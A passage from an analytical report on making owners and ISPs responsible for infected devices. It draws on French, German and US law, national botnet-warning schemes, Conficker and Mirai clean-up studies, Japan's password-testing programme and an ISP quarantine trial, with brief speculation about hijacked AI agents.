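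The 75% figure has a different problem, since the agency can only count the people it detects again. Edition Multimedia (2017) described a study by Jean Berbinau and Patrick Waelbroeck, who found that detection was so haphazard that it was unlikely to catch the same subscriber twice within six months. About 10% of people who received a first warning received a second. It is hard to believe that the first email stopped the other 90%, and many of them probably carried on undetected.

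A survey by Arcom comes closer to measuring compliance with the law. Among subscribers who had received a warning, 65% said they had reduced their illegal consumption and half had uninstalled their peer-to-peer software, but only 39% had configured and secured their Wi-Fi. People may exaggerate to please a regulator, and some presumably had secure Wi-Fi already. Still, more people seem to have changed their behaviour than secured their equipment. This is discouraging for using the same method against infected cameras, because their owners have no bad behaviour to give up and would have only the technical task to do.

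The system was also expensive. The state's subsidy to Hadopi was €10.1 million in 2010 and €11.4 million in 2011, according to another ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale. Over its first ten years the agency cost taxpayers €82 million and produced €87,000 in fines, according to a calculation by the news site Next INpact that TorrentFreak (2020) reported. The comparison is a little unfair, because Hadopi's main aim was to educate people, and some of its budget presumably paid for other work.

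Arcom's more recent accounts list the graduated response separately. It cost €1.33 million in 2024, including about €413,000 to compensate ISPs for identifying their customers. Prosecutors receive around 1,400 files a year, and Arcom learned of 999 outcomes in 2024, nearly half of them financial penalties. The agency therefore spent roughly €2,700 per financial penalty, before any court costs, for an offence with a maximum fine of €1,500. The spending looks more reasonable as a way of sending warnings. Arcom sends several tens of thousands a year, so each one probably costs a few tens of euros, not vastly more than the €16 that an ISP told Van Eeten and Bauer it spent on calling a customer.

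### How the courts cut the French system back

Four associations, including the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, challenged the decree that allows the agency to process subscribers' data. In April 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled that ISPs can be required to keep records of who used which address, even for prosecuting minor offences, provided that they store them separately from other customer data. The court was more worried about the agency linking a person's name to the titles of the works. Rees (2026), in *Hadopi : Matignon attaqué pour n’avoir pas respecté une décision de justice*, gives the example of sexual orientation, which an official might infer from a list of films. Once the agency has linked a subscriber's name to titles twice, it needs approval from a court or an independent body before doing so again.

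The Conseil d'État applied this ruling on 30 April 2026. It found that the decree neither required separate storage nor provided for approval before the third step, and it ordered the government to correct both faults. Until then, Arcom may link names to titles only to send the first two warnings. Rees reported that the government had still not acted by September, and the same associations went back to court. For now, owners in France whose connections are misused may receive an email and a registered letter, but they face no fine under this scheme.

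The privacy objection is weaker for infected devices. A report that an address is scanning for open Telnet connections doesn't reveal which films anyone watches, so courts would have less reason to intervene against a warning system built on such reports. Reports about AI agents could be more sensitive, because a description of what an agent was doing on someone's PC might include details of their emails, finances or health. An agency that collected several such reports on one household would face much the same objection as Arcom.

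### Open Wi-Fi in Germany

German courts imposed a similar duty without a special statute or agency. They used an old doctrine called *Störerhaftung*, or "disturber's liability", which let them order someone who contributes to a violation of another person's rights to stop contributing, even if that person did not commit the violation. In 2010 the Federal Court of Justice applied it to a man whose connection had been used to share a song while he was on holiday. It held that he did not owe damages but should have secured his Wi-Fi with a password of his own. Wolters Kluwer's *Mc Fadden Drills Another Hole in the E-Commerce Directive* describes the ruling as requiring most operators of Wi-Fi networks to use passwords.

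The court kept the duty within an ordinary person's abilities. A private owner needed only the protection that was usual when the router was installed, and did not have to keep upgrading it. In a later case, in 2016, the court held that an owner could rely on the maker's password if it was unique to that router. This is a useful precedent for cameras because it makes the owner's duty depend on what the maker has already done. An owner who leaves "123456" in place has arguably been careless, but one who relies on a password the maker chose for that one device has not.

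Tobias Mc Fadden, who ran a lighting and sound shop, left his Wi-Fi open to attract the attention of passers-by and neighbours, according to *Tobias Mc Fadden v Sony Music Entertainment Germany GmbH* on Stanford's WILMap. In 2010 somebody used the network to offer a piece of music Sony held the rights to. The German court hearing the dispute asked the CJEU whether EU law protected Mc Fadden as it protects other internet access providers.

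The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-484/14 Tobias Mc Fadden v Sony Music Entertainment* (2016) held that Mc Fadden was not liable for what visitors did on his open Wi-Fi network, although a court could order him to protect it with a password. It added that users should have to identify themselves to get the password, since otherwise the password would not deter anyone. A café under such an order would have to check customers' names or give up open Wi-Fi.

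German legislators wanted more public Wi-Fi, and in 2017 they went further than the CJEU had required. They freed operators from damages, from orders to stop violations by their users, and from the associated legal costs. In exchange, copyright holders can ask an operator to block access to particular material if they have no other remedy. The Federal Court of Justice accepted the reform in 2018. Seven years after the first ruling, the legislature had decided that a duty on owners was suppressing something useful, much as Hamdani had predicted for liability on ISPs. The same concern applies to openly shared computers and AI tools, which people would miss if owners closed them for fear of a lawsuit, but not to an infected camera, whose attacks nobody would miss.

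### American limits on liability for subscribers and ISPs

American copyright holders have also sued internet subscribers over downloads made through their connections. In *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales*, the owners of the film *The Cobbler* traced a download to an internet address registered to Thomas Gonzales, who ran an adult care home where residents and visitors could use the connection. In 2018 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, held that being the registered subscriber was not enough to support a claim against him. It also refused to hold him liable for failing to police the connection after receiving notices, because he had not encouraged anyone to copy the film.

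The French statute was designed to avoid this problem of proof. An IP address usually identifies a subscriber, so it is reasonable evidence that a connection was badly secured but poor evidence of who did the copying. It is even weaker evidence of who is responsible for malware, because it leads to a household that may have a dozen devices, and nobody there may have done anything. An address can be enough to trigger a duty to investigate after a warning, but much more evidence is needed to impose a duty to pay.

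Copyright holders had more success, for a while, against ISPs. Sony and other music companies sued Cox Communications, relying on more than 163,000 notices that a monitoring firm had sent about Cox's customers. According to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs in Cox* (2026), they argued that Cox kept repeat offenders online for their subscription fees while it cut off customers who didn't pay. A Virginia jury agreed and awarded $1 billion. An appeals court set aside the award but upheld part of the finding against Cox.

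On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Cox, holding that an ISP is liable for contributing to a customer's infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. The copyright holder can show this intent only by proving that the ISP encouraged the infringement or offered a service tailored to it (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers*, 2026). Knowing about the infringement and continuing to provide ordinary internet access is not enough. All nine justices agreed on the outcome, but two did not join the reasoning (Schmitz, *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment, et al*, 2026). Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, would have left room for other forms of liability (AIPLA, *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music*, 2026).

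*Cox* is a copyright case and doesn't decide whether an ISP that ignores reports of malware is negligent. But it makes American courts less likely to extend existing doctrines to create the kind of ISP liability that Lichtman and Posner wanted. Hardly any ISP intends its customers' cameras to attack websites, so under a similar test of intent it could ignore 163,000 warnings about them without becoming liable. Congress could still impose a duty to respond, and after *Cox* a statute looks like the more realistic route.

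### Why strict liability works for cars

Car owners already bear much heavier duties than any of these, and people rarely object. In Germany, a car's keeper, usually the person it is registered to, must pay for injuries and property damage the car causes on the road, up to a fixed limit, even if someone else was driving and the keeper did nothing wrong. If that seems fair for cars, a legislator might ask why computer owners should be exempt from similar liability.

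Holding owners liable is easier with cars partly because cars are registered. Every car has a plate, and a public authority records whose it is, so a witness who notes the number can identify the person who must pay. An internet address is a poor substitute because it belongs to a connection rather than a device, and Hadopi could not always trace even the connection. Registering every camera and router would be a huge task for a small benefit. But a firm that rents out computers in a data centre already knows which machines it owns and which account was using each one. Registration is therefore realistic for commercial hardware, but for households only if an ISP acts as the go-between.

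Compulsory insurance makes the rule bearable. A German keeper cannot register a car without it, and the victim can claim directly from the insurer, so an accident doesn't ruin the keeper or leave the victim with nothing. EU countries also maintain funds for victims of uninsured or unidentified vehicles. Insurers can price this risk because crashes are frequent and mostly independent. They also charge careful drivers less, which restores some of the incentive to drive carefully that insurance removes.

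No comparable system exists for household devices, and one would be difficult to build. A single flaw can expose hundreds of thousands of identical cameras in the same week, so an insurer would receive the claims all at once. Even businesses insuring their own losses have found gaps in their cover. Heverly cites Cloud Nine, a small British ISP that shut down after a sustained attack and told its customers that its insurance would not pay to bring its servers back online. Compulsory cover is easier to imagine for companies that run many machines, but these companies also often use the same software and would share its flaws.

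The harm a car does is also visible. A collision happens in one place, usually in front of the driver, and leaves damage that an expert can inspect. The owner of an infected camera sees no sign of the attack, and the victim, who sees traffic from hundreds of thousands of addresses, cannot say how much of the damage came from any one of them. An agent's theft from a bank account is more like a car collision in this respect, because the loss is obvious and the bank has a record of the payment. But the record may lead only to a hijacked PC whose owner did not know about the theft.

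A large compute provider could meet the first condition now and perhaps the second with some effort, but a household with a camera meets none of them. German law also has an exception for theft: a thief who takes a car is liable in place of its keeper, unless the keeper's carelessness made the theft possible. A legislator who copied the car rule would therefore excuse the owner of a hijacked computer in most cases. In the rest, the legislator would have to decide how much care the owner should have taken to keep the intruder out, which is the question strict liability was supposed to avoid.

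## Finding infected machines and telling their owners

An owner can comply with a duty to act on a warning only if the warning arrives, which requires several organisations to cooperate. A trap or a scan records the address of a suspicious machine, a clearing house passes the address to the right ISP, the ISP works out which customer was using it, and someone tells the customer, who has to find and clean the device. Some infected machines are missed at every step. If each of the five steps succeeded 80% of the time, only about a third of infections would end with a clean device.

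### From a suspicious address to a household

The usual way to find infected machines is to give them something to contact. The network telescope that recorded Mirai's probes did this with unused IP addresses. A spam trap does it with a mail domain that nobody uses for real correspondence, so nearly everything it receives is spam. In the late 2000s, infected machines sent some 80 to 90% of all spam. One trap received 63 billion messages from about 138 million IP addresses between 2005 and 2008. *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation* (van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues, 2010) traced those addresses to countries and ISPs.

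A third method is the sinkhole, a server that replaces the attackers' own. Conficker, a worm that began infecting Windows PCs in November 2008, made each infected PC try 250 new domain names a day in search of instructions. An industry working group seized the names before the attackers could use them, and its servers logged every PC that connected. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) used almost six years of these logs in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*.

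A sinkhole produces few false alarms but covers only one botnet. A spam trap covers many botnets but misses machines that don't send spam, or whose ISP stops them from sending mail directly. Neither would be likely to detect an AI agent that an intruder had installed on a household's PC to try stolen banking logins. A bank that noticed the agent might have only an internet address, which, like the addresses a spam trap collects, doesn't identify the PC's owner.

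ISPs reassign IP addresses, some very often. Around 2011 a German connection typically got a new address every 24 hours, while a Dutch connection could keep one for months, according to Asghari and colleagues. A German ISP that receives a report without an exact time may therefore warn the wrong household. Even with an exact time, the ISP needs a record of who had the address then. French ISPs, for example, could not trace some of Hadopi's reports.

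Many people can also share one address. Asghari and colleagues left India out of their comparison because ISPs there seemed to put many customers behind the same address, which made counting infected machines hopeless. If 500 employees in an office share an address, a warning to all of them is nearly useless. The ISP does better to send the network's administrator the time of the incident and the technical details that distinguish one machine's traffic from another's.

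A home router normally gives every device the same public address, so the ISP can see that a device in the home is infected, but often not which one. Knowing the type of malware helps, since a report of Mirai points to a camera, recorder or router rather than a laptop. Without that information, customers may clean a healthy PC.

Most of these difficulties disappear in a data centre, where the compute provider's records link each machine to an account. The provider may still not know which of the customer's programs is responsible, or whether the customer started it.

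### Getting the customer's attention

*Recommendations for the Remediation of Bots in ISP Networks* (Livingood, Mody and O'Reirdan, 2012), the main technical guidance for ISPs, covers the whole process from detection to clean-up. Three employees of Comcast, a large American provider, wrote it. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards, published it as RFC 6561, but its advice is not binding.

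Livingood and colleagues recommend that ISPs combine several signs of infection before contacting a customer, because false alarms destroy trust. But the machine may join an attack while the ISP is checking, so they prefer warning a customer of a likely infection to waiting for certainty. They would let customers choose how to receive warnings but not opt out of them. They also recommend that ISPs keep records of who used which address for only as long as it takes to trace an infection.

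They also recommend using more than one way of reaching the customer, since all of them often fail.

| Method | Advantage | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Cheap | The customer doesn't use that address, a filter treats the warning as spam, or an intruder deletes it |
| Telephone call | Suits urgent cases | Calls are expensive in large numbers, and customers may take them for telemarketing |
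| Letter | Needs only a billing address | It is slow, and printing and postage cost money |
| Text message | People usually read it | There is little room for instructions, and the number may be out of date |
| Notice in the web browser | Reaches customers while they are online, without interrupting calls or games | It never reaches a device without a browser |

Criminals make it harder to warn owners by sending fake warnings that lead to more malware. A customer who ignores an unexpected email about an infection may be following security advice. Email seems to have been ineffective, at least for Mirai. Çetin found no observable difference in clean-up between customers who received an email and customers who received no warning.

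Warnings to professionals have worked better. In another of Çetin's experiments, hosting providers received reports that criminals had taken over websites on their servers to steal passwords. The providers cleaned up significantly more of the reported sites than of similar unreported ones. Results did not differ significantly between reports from an individual, a university and an established anti-malware organisation, but providers who opened a linked page of instructions acted faster. A compute provider with a hijacked agent on its machines is much more like these hosting companies than like a household with a camera, so a duty to act on reports is more likely to work for compute providers.

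Even a customer who reads the warning may not be able to remove the infection. Livingood and colleagues say that removing a bot may be beyond the average user, and that often the only way to be sure it is gone is to erase the drive and reinstall everything. Games consoles and household appliances may need tools from their manufacturer. Conficker blocked access to well-known security websites, so a link to a clean-up tool might not load. Mirai is far easier to remove, unless the device's password can't be changed.

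The guidance is least helpful about customers who can act but won't. Livingood and colleagues suggest that ISPs track repeated infections and take stronger steps, up to closing the account, but they regard this as a business decision and make no technical recommendation. A law that required owners to act on warnings would have to define how long they have, what counts as a reasonable attempt, and who pays if they need a technician.

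### National schemes to warn infected customers

Several governments and industry groups tried to organise this process nationally. In Finland, the national computer emergency team, the telecoms regulator and the main ISPs have run a joint system for reporting and cleaning up infections since 2005.

Japan followed in 2006 with the Cyber Clean Center, a five-year project. According to APWG's *Model Desktop Clean Up Programs* (2013), two government ministries sat on the steering committee, and three specialised bodies handled prevention, virus removal and countermeasures. One of them, Telecom-ISAC, supplied data that helped ISPs find their infected customers. ISPs joined voluntarily. A programme called ACTIVE later replaced the centre.

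Germany's scheme focused more on helping people after the warning. In 2010 eco, the German internet industry association, opened an advisory centre called Botfrei ("bot-free") with some government funding. ISPs told customers about infections, and Botfrei offered them free removal tools, an online forum and a call centre. ISPs elsewhere were starting similar services on their own. In Britain, Virgin Media sent affected customers instructions and offered to clean their computers for a fee, according to Virus Bulletin's *Worldwide anti-botnet initiatives* (2010), while Comcast was expanding a detection service it had started a year earlier.

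Australia's largest ISPs drew up a voluntary code of practice, the iCode, under pressure from the government. The plan was for them to contact infected customers and filter their connections, and the scheme was active by late 2011. The Australian Government's *icode Review* focused partly on education, and its recommendations included making customers aware of the risks of connected home devices.

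In the Netherlands, ISPs that together held more than 90% of the market signed an agreement to deal with botnets in their networks. The two largest, KPN and Ziggo, ran their own programmes until a joint scheme, AbuseHub, brought in all the main providers. Ireland and South Korea had national schemes too.

CSRIC, an advisory council to the US Federal Communications Commission, set up a group that studied these examples from Japan, Australia, Finland and Germany, among others, before the United States wrote its own code. CSRIC's *Working Group 7 Final Report* (2012) presented that code, which was voluntary and asked ISPs to act against bots. The group's chairman, Michael O'Reirdan, also co-wrote the Comcast guidance published the same month.

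These schemes reported plenty of activity. Botfrei, for instance, counted website visits and clean-ups, and pointed to falling infection rates in Germany. But many of its visitors came without any prompt from their ISP, so they presumably already cared about security and might have cleaned their PCs anyway. Finding out whether the schemes worked required comparing countries that had them with countries that didn't.

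### A few ISPs with most of the infections

The spam-trap study by van Eeten and colleagues first established that ISPs were the right organisations to involve. They looked at 200 ISPs that together held most of the market in 40 countries. Between 63 and 69% of the addresses sending spam worldwide belonged to these ISPs, so most infected machines were on their networks rather than those of universities, corporations or disreputable hosting providers.

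The infections were also concentrated. In 2008 ten ISPs accounted for around 30% of the addresses worldwide, and 50 ISPs for more than half. The other 150 added eight percentage points. Computerworld reported that a longer version of the study for the OECD, with data up to 2009, found the same concentration. A government or an international body would therefore need to persuade a few dozen large, well-known companies, which is far more practical than regulating tens of thousands of small ones.

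Size accounted for much of the variation, since an ISP with more customers has more infected customers. But infection counts still differed by a factor of a hundred among ISPs of similar size, and often by more than a factor of ten within one country. Thirty-four ISPs were among the 50 with the most infected machines in all four years. Since some ISPs did much better than competitors under the same laws, ISPs seem to have a good deal of freedom to reduce infections.

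Many ISPs were doing very little compared with the scale of the problem. One with more than four million customers said it contacted about 1,000 of them a month. Security researchers at the time estimated that around 5% of connected machines were infected, which would have meant 200,000 at this ISP. Even if the true rate was 1%, it was contacting only one in 40 affected customers each month, and some of those may not have cleaned their machines.

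The study gives only weak evidence that government policy helped. ISPs had somewhat fewer infected machines per customer in countries that had joined the London Action Plan, an international agreement to cooperate against spam. The agreement didn't deal with botnets, so Van Eeten and colleagues used membership as a sign of a government's general commitment to security. When they added other factors, the direction of the effect depended on how they set up the model. Internet Governance Project's *New OECD study on role of ISPs in fighting infected machines* (2010) summarised the longer version of the study as finding that government efforts "seem to help", and the data don't support a much stronger claim.

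The results show that large ISPs had slightly fewer infections per customer than small ones, even though they appeared repeatedly on lists of the worst offenders. This counts against a common belief, which Moore and other researchers had defended, that large ISPs neglect security because other networks cannot realistically block them. Van Eeten and colleagues suggest that large ISPs may have had to automate their handling of infections because of their size. If so, a duty to process reports would burden small ISPs more, unless a clearing house or a shared service did some of the work.

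### Did national centres speed up the Conficker clean-up?

The Conficker worm was an unusually good test of the national schemes. Microsoft had issued a patch for the flaw before the worm spread, though a third of machines still lacked it in January 2009. The attackers lost control of nearly the whole botnet that year and later abandoned it. From then on, the number of infected PCs depended mostly on how quickly people cleaned or replaced them, rather than on new tricks by the attackers.

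Asghari and colleagues compared 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014. They counted addresses hour by hour, because a weekly count would have made Germany, with its daily changes of address, look much worse than the Netherlands. In each country the number of infected machines rose, levelled off and then shrank by a roughly constant percentage. They described the last phase with the formula

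N(t) = H × e^(−γ(t − t_p))

where N is the number of infected machines in week t, H is the number at the peak, t_p is the week of the peak and γ (gamma) is the rate of clean-up. A higher γ means a faster decline. The median was 0.009 per week, so over a year the number fell by 1 − e^(−0.009 × 52), or 37%. At that rate it takes about a year and a half to get rid of half the infections. The slowest countries managed around 23% a year and the fastest more than 50%.

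Countries with national schemes were scattered across this range. Asghari and colleagues tested whether the typical clean-up rate differed between countries with and without a scheme, and got a p-value of 0.54. If the schemes made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this big more than half the time.

They then considered why a real effect might not have shown up. In most of these countries, the large majority of infected machines were on the networks of consumer ISPs, which makes it less likely that the schemes missed them by not covering company networks. Participants in Germany and the Netherlands said they had sent the Conficker data to ISPs, which suggests that the schemes hadn't ignored it. The ISPs may still have received the reports and done nothing, because a botnet without a controller seemed harmless. That would explain the result but wouldn't make the schemes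 look any better, since their purpose was to get ISPs to act.

Leaving these PCs alone was also a mistake. About 15% of the IP addresses infected with GameOver Zeus, a more dangerous botnet, also appeared in the Conficker logs. That figure is uncertain because addresses change and are shared, but a day-by-day comparison still found a 6% overlap. An owner whose PC has been infected for years is likely to have other infections.

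The comparison could easily have missed a modest benefit, because only about half a dozen countries had a scheme. The schemes also started at different times, and eco staff said that much of Germany's response to Conficker took place before Botfrei opened. In the Netherlands, consumer ISPs' share of the country's infected machines fell from 72% in 2010 to 37% in 2013, which suggests that Dutch ISPs were doing something effective even though the country as a whole did not stand out. The study rules out a dramatic effect from setting up a national centre, but it doesn't show that warning customers is useless.

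Software piracy and technological development together explained 78% of the variation in these peaks between countries. Countries with high piracy rates had a peak about 5.5 times as high, per vulnerable PC, as countries with low rates and a similar level of technological development. People with pirated copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates because they fear an update will disable the software. Asghari and colleagues conclude that automatic updates and clean-ups that need no action from the owner are among the strongest tools available, and they want updates to reach pirated copies too.

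In many countries, Conficker infections fell more slowly than the number of people using the vulnerable versions of Windows, so owners of infected PCs were slower than average even to buy a new computer. Two North American ISPs that warned their customers about Conficker said that some ignored repeated notices and others were soon infected again. Infections peaked at a relatively low level at both ISPs, so the warnings may have helped, but some owners seem not to respond to any warning.

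Finland has had consistently low infection rates for years, which gives some grounds for optimism. Asghari and colleagues credit its long-running system, though one wealthy country with many other advantages is weak evidence for that. They propose that ISPs in other countries commit to acting on reliable data such as sinkhole logs, even for botnets that no longer have a controller, and that persistent infections be used to measure whether ISPs are keeping that commitment. A regulator could check this without reading anyone's traffic, because infected machines connect to the sinkhole on their own.

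### Japan's search for weak passwords

The schemes of the 2000s dealt mainly with PCs. After Mirai, Japan had to find a way to warn people about devices they rarely looked at. In October 2017 the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), a state research institute, noticed more Mirai-like probes reaching its network telescope and traced them to one Japanese ISP. According to Noroozian, Rodriguez and colleagues (2021) in *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware?*, NICT alerted the ISP in November, and the ISP found many devices without automatic updates, all from one popular manufacturer. The manufacturer and Japan's computer emergency team then issued public warnings. By February 2018 infections at the ISP had fallen sharply.

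The number of devices there that accepted Telnet connections from outside fell at almost the same time. The ISP had probably blocked the connections itself, although Noroozian and colleagues could not confirm this. If so, the chain worked because the ISP could act without waiting for thousands of households to read a message.

In February 2019 NICT and the communications ministry began a more intrusive programme called NOTICE. NICT tries common passwords on cameras, routers and other devices at Japanese IP addresses, rather than waiting for signs of infection. If one works, the ISP contacts the owner. Logging in to someone else's device without permission is normally a crime in Japan, so in 2018 parliament amended the law governing NICT to allow the tests for about five years.

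Critics objected that the state was entering people's devices without their consent, and that somebody who can log in to a camera may be able to watch through it. The government replied that NICT would only check whether a password worked, not look at what was on the device. In the Comcast guidance, Livingood and colleagues had already advised ISPs against scanning customers' connections for vulnerable machines, a much less intrusive practice. They warned that scans can crash a service or look like an attack, and that home routers hide many devices from scans anyway.

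By the first results, in June 2019, NICT had tested about 90 million addresses at 33 ISPs. Between 31,000 and 42,000 of them offered a login prompt, and NICT got into only 147. Most owners may have had better passwords than people feared, or NICT's list of passwords to try may have been too short. Mirai could also have hidden some devices, because it closes the Telnet service on machines it infects. Password tests therefore find devices that are open to infection but can miss those already infected. A telescope detects the infected ones, and Japan sent warnings based on both methods. Another amendment, in force since April 2024, allowed NOTICE to continue and extended it to devices with other known flaws.

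A similar programme for AI agents might look for agent software that accepts commands from strangers. This would raise a more serious privacy problem than testing a camera's password, where an official can stop at the login. To find out whether an agent will obey a stranger, the official has to give it an instruction, and the agent may have access to its owner's email and bank account.

### What distinguished ISPs with fewer Mirai infections

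NOTICE is based on the assumption that fewer exposed devices will mean fewer infections. Noroozian and colleagues tested a version of this idea on 342 ISPs in 83 countries, using data from January 2016 to May 2020. They measured Mirai infections with NICT's network telescope, which covered about 300,000 unused addresses, and used regular internet scans to count the devices that strangers could reach through Telnet and other services that Mirai exploited. They also used data on other malware in each network to gauge how well the ISP and its customers dealt with infections in general, which they call network hygiene.

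The number of subscribers explained about half the variation in Mirai infections among ISPs, but infection counts could still differ a thousandfold between ISPs of similar size. More than three quarters of the ISPs had reduced the number of devices reachable through Telnet and file-transfer services. But once Noroozian and colleagues accounted for other factors, these reductions were not significantly associated with the number of infections.

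ISPs with better general hygiene had fewer infected IoT devices. The researchers compared the quarter of ISPs that had reduced ordinary malware most, chiefly on Windows PCs, with the quarter that had reduced it least. Other things being equal, the first group had at least 29% fewer Mirai infections and at least 48% fewer infections with other IoT malware. The full model explained 84% of the variation between ISPs.

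It is odd that closing the ports Mirai used appeared to make no difference. The most likely explanation is that later variants used other ports, and an ISP cannot close them all. Noroozian and colleagues point out that infections might have been higher without the closures. The Japanese ISP's experience suggests that blocking can work against a particular variant if the ISP does it quickly, even if it achieves little over four years.

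The hygiene result doesn't prove that good ISP practices caused the lower infection rates. The study's data did not show what any ISP did, and could not be used to separate the ISP's efforts from those of its customers. A network whose customers replaced old equipment more often would probably have fewer infections of every kind, whatever its ISP did. The changes in hygiene also overlapped in time with the Mirai infections they were supposed to explain.

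Even so, the finding supports a general duty on ISPs to deal with reported infections over a rule that names particular ports or a particular botnet. An ISP that already has staff to read reports, records to match them to customers and a way to reach those customers can use them to handle a report about a hijacked agent. A rule requiring the ISP to block Telnet would be useless against an agent that connects to the same websites as everyone else.

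## Cutting off infected customers until they clean up

Customers can overlook an email, but they notice when their connection stops working. Some ISPs therefore place infected customers in a *walled garden*, a restricted connection that shows them a warning and clean-up instructions and blocks most of the internet until the ISP releases them. This is a much stronger measure than the messages that most national schemes relied on, and one of the few measures against infected household devices that researchers have tested with a control group.

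### How a walled garden works

Livingood and colleagues distinguish a leaky walled garden, which blocks only the destinations the ISP considers malicious, from a strict one, which blocks everything except a short list of approved sites. Guidance from M3AAWG, an industry group that works against spam and malware, requires ISPs to make clear to customers what puts them in a walled garden and what gets them out.

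*Let Me Out!* (Çetin, Altena and colleagues, 2018) describes a strict version at a European ISP with several million customers. The ISP receives a daily list of infected addresses from the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit, and restricts the connections of the customers who were using them. These customers can reach only 41 approved sites, which include clean-up tools, antivirus companies, Microsoft updates, webmail and online banking. If they try to visit any other site, their browser shows a page that explains the infection and how to remove it. They receive the same text by email.

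To get reconnected, a customer fills in a form saying what they did about the infection, and the connection returns at once. A customer can do this twice in 30 days. After that, they have to persuade the ISP's staff, who may ask for evidence such as the log of a virus scan. Customers who do nothing get their connection back after 30 days. The staff can't see whether the device is clean in any of these cases, so they learn that a cleanup failed only if the customer appears in a later report.

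The ISP exempts business and mobile customers on the list from quarantine, and it doesn't move anyone into the walled garden at weekends. Staff may also spare victims of ransomware, who already know they are infected and may need the internet to recover their files.

### What 1,208 customers did in quarantine

Between April and October 2017, the ISP quarantined 1,208 customers a total of 1,736 times. Çetin and colleagues counted a customer as clean if the same infection did not reappear within 30 days of release. By that measure, 73% cleaned up during their first quarantine, including 4% who caught the same malware again later.

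Two-thirds of customers released themselves the first time, and 71% of them were clean afterwards, compared with 75% of those whom staff released. The 42 customers who waited the full 30 days did best, at 86%, possibly because Microsoft's removal tool arrived with a Windows update in the meantime. Self-release could still encourage people to click through without cleaning anything, and these figures can't rule that out because customers chose their own way out. But the difference between self-release and staff release is small, and checking every release by hand would take a lot of staff time.

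Repeat quarantines were less successful. Of the 303 customers quarantined a second time, 53% cleaned up, as did 56% of the 139 quarantined a third time. Some customers apparently learned how to get out without cleaning up. Those who released themselves while still infected had spent a median of ten hours in their first quarantine but less than four in their second. Others did learn to clean up, since the median for customers who released themselves after removing the infection also fell, from eleven hours to eight. About 4% of customers had four or more quarantines, and three customers had seven.

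The study had no control group, so it could not show how many of these customers would have got rid of the infection anyway. That number turned out to be very high for Mirai.

### The Mirai trial

Çetin and colleagues followed 220 customers with Mirai infections. The ISP quarantined 97 of them between June and October 2017, using its standard message. From November 2017 to April 2018, the researchers randomly divided the other 123 into three groups. The ISP quarantined one group with a clearer message that had numbered steps, only emailed the second, and told the third nothing for 14 days. The researchers also tracked infected customers on two of the ISP's other networks, a cheaper consumer brand and a business service, neither of which warned customers about infected IoT devices.

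They looked for each customer in the Shadowserver reports, in data from a network telescope, and in break-in attempts recorded by decoy devices. A customer counted as clean after 14 days only if none of these sources showed an infection during the following 21 days either. This rule moved 34 customers, 15% of the total, from clean to infected. It may have misclassified a few of them, because a device that was cleaned and then caught Mirai again looks the same as one that was never cleaned.

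| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median length of infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine, clearer message (randomised) | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only (randomised) | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No warning (randomised) | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Quarantine, standard message | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |
| Cheaper brand, no warning | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
| Business network, no warning | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

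The difference between quarantine and no warning was statistically significant (p = 0.036). Email made no visible difference. When the researchers later phoned customers, 8 of the 16 they reached in the email group remembered the message, compared with 58 of the 60 who had been in quarantine. The clearer message did not work significantly better than the standard one, although customers who received it complained less.

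Quarantined customers often got rid of the infection even though they understood the problem poorly. About a third told the ISP they had run a virus scanner on their PC. They took longer than the others, but 90% of them were clean within two weeks. Many had also unplugged a device, which is easy to understand and stops the infection but leaves the customer without the device.

### Why so many devices cleaned themselves

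Restarting a device removes Mirai, so anyone who switches off a video recorder at night cleans it without knowing. In the group that received no warning, around 37% of infections appeared only once or twice and were gone within an hour. Some of these devices may have been storage drives briefly connected at a friend's house. Businesses probably leave their cameras and routers running, which would explain why infections lasted longest on the business network.

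Çetin and colleagues checked whether the high clean-up rate was an error. The ISP's records showed which addresses each customer had used, so the researchers would not mistake a change of address for a clean-up. Nobody in the control group had received another security warning during the 14 days. Many infections also disappeared over time at four other ISPs in the same country, though not all of those ISPs sent warnings.

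However, these devices should soon have caught Mirai again through the same passwords. In their laboratory, the researchers infected a camera, a printer, a router, three storage drives and a satellite receiver, all of which still had their factory passwords and were directly exposed to the internet. Restarting the devices removed Mirai from all seven, but six caught it again once they were back online, after average times that ranged from 2 to 47 minutes. The camera stayed clean for 48 hours because it blocked all logins for half an hour after each failed attempt.

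In people's homes, only 5 of the 97 customers in the first quarantine group reappeared in the data during five months of monitoring. Some had presumably left a device unplugged or reset their router, which on certain models closes the openings through which outsiders reach a camera. That can't explain why most customers who received no warning also stayed out of the data for at least three weeks. The researchers say they have no satisfactory explanation. They could not rule out that other malware had taken over some of the devices and gone unnoticed because it lacked Mirai's signature, but the devices did not reappear in the Shadowserver or decoy data either.

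### How many extra clean-ups quarantine produces

Suppose an ISP has 1,000 customers infected with Mirai. At the cleanup rates in the randomised groups, about 740 would be clean after two weeks if the ISP did nothing and about 920 if it quarantined them all, a gain of 180. If the business network is the baseline instead, only 580 would clean up unaided, and the gain would be 340.

The lower estimate is more reliable because customers were assigned to its groups at random, whereas businesses own different devices and use them differently. But 180 is still a rough estimate, because the two groups had only 40 and 43 customers. From sampling error alone, the true gain could be anywhere from about 30 to about 330.

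Quarantine looks better when speed matters. After five days, 88% of quarantined customers were clean, compared with 60% of those who had heard nothing. A strict walled garden also prevents a device from taking part in attacks before its owner acts.

However, the ISP has to cut off all 1,000 customers to gain 180 additional clean-ups, which is five to six customers for each one. Waiting a day and checking again might spare more than a third of the customers, since that many infections vanished within an hour. The remaining infected devices could attack other people for an extra day, so waiting makes more sense when a botnet is only searching for new devices than when it is in the middle of an attack.

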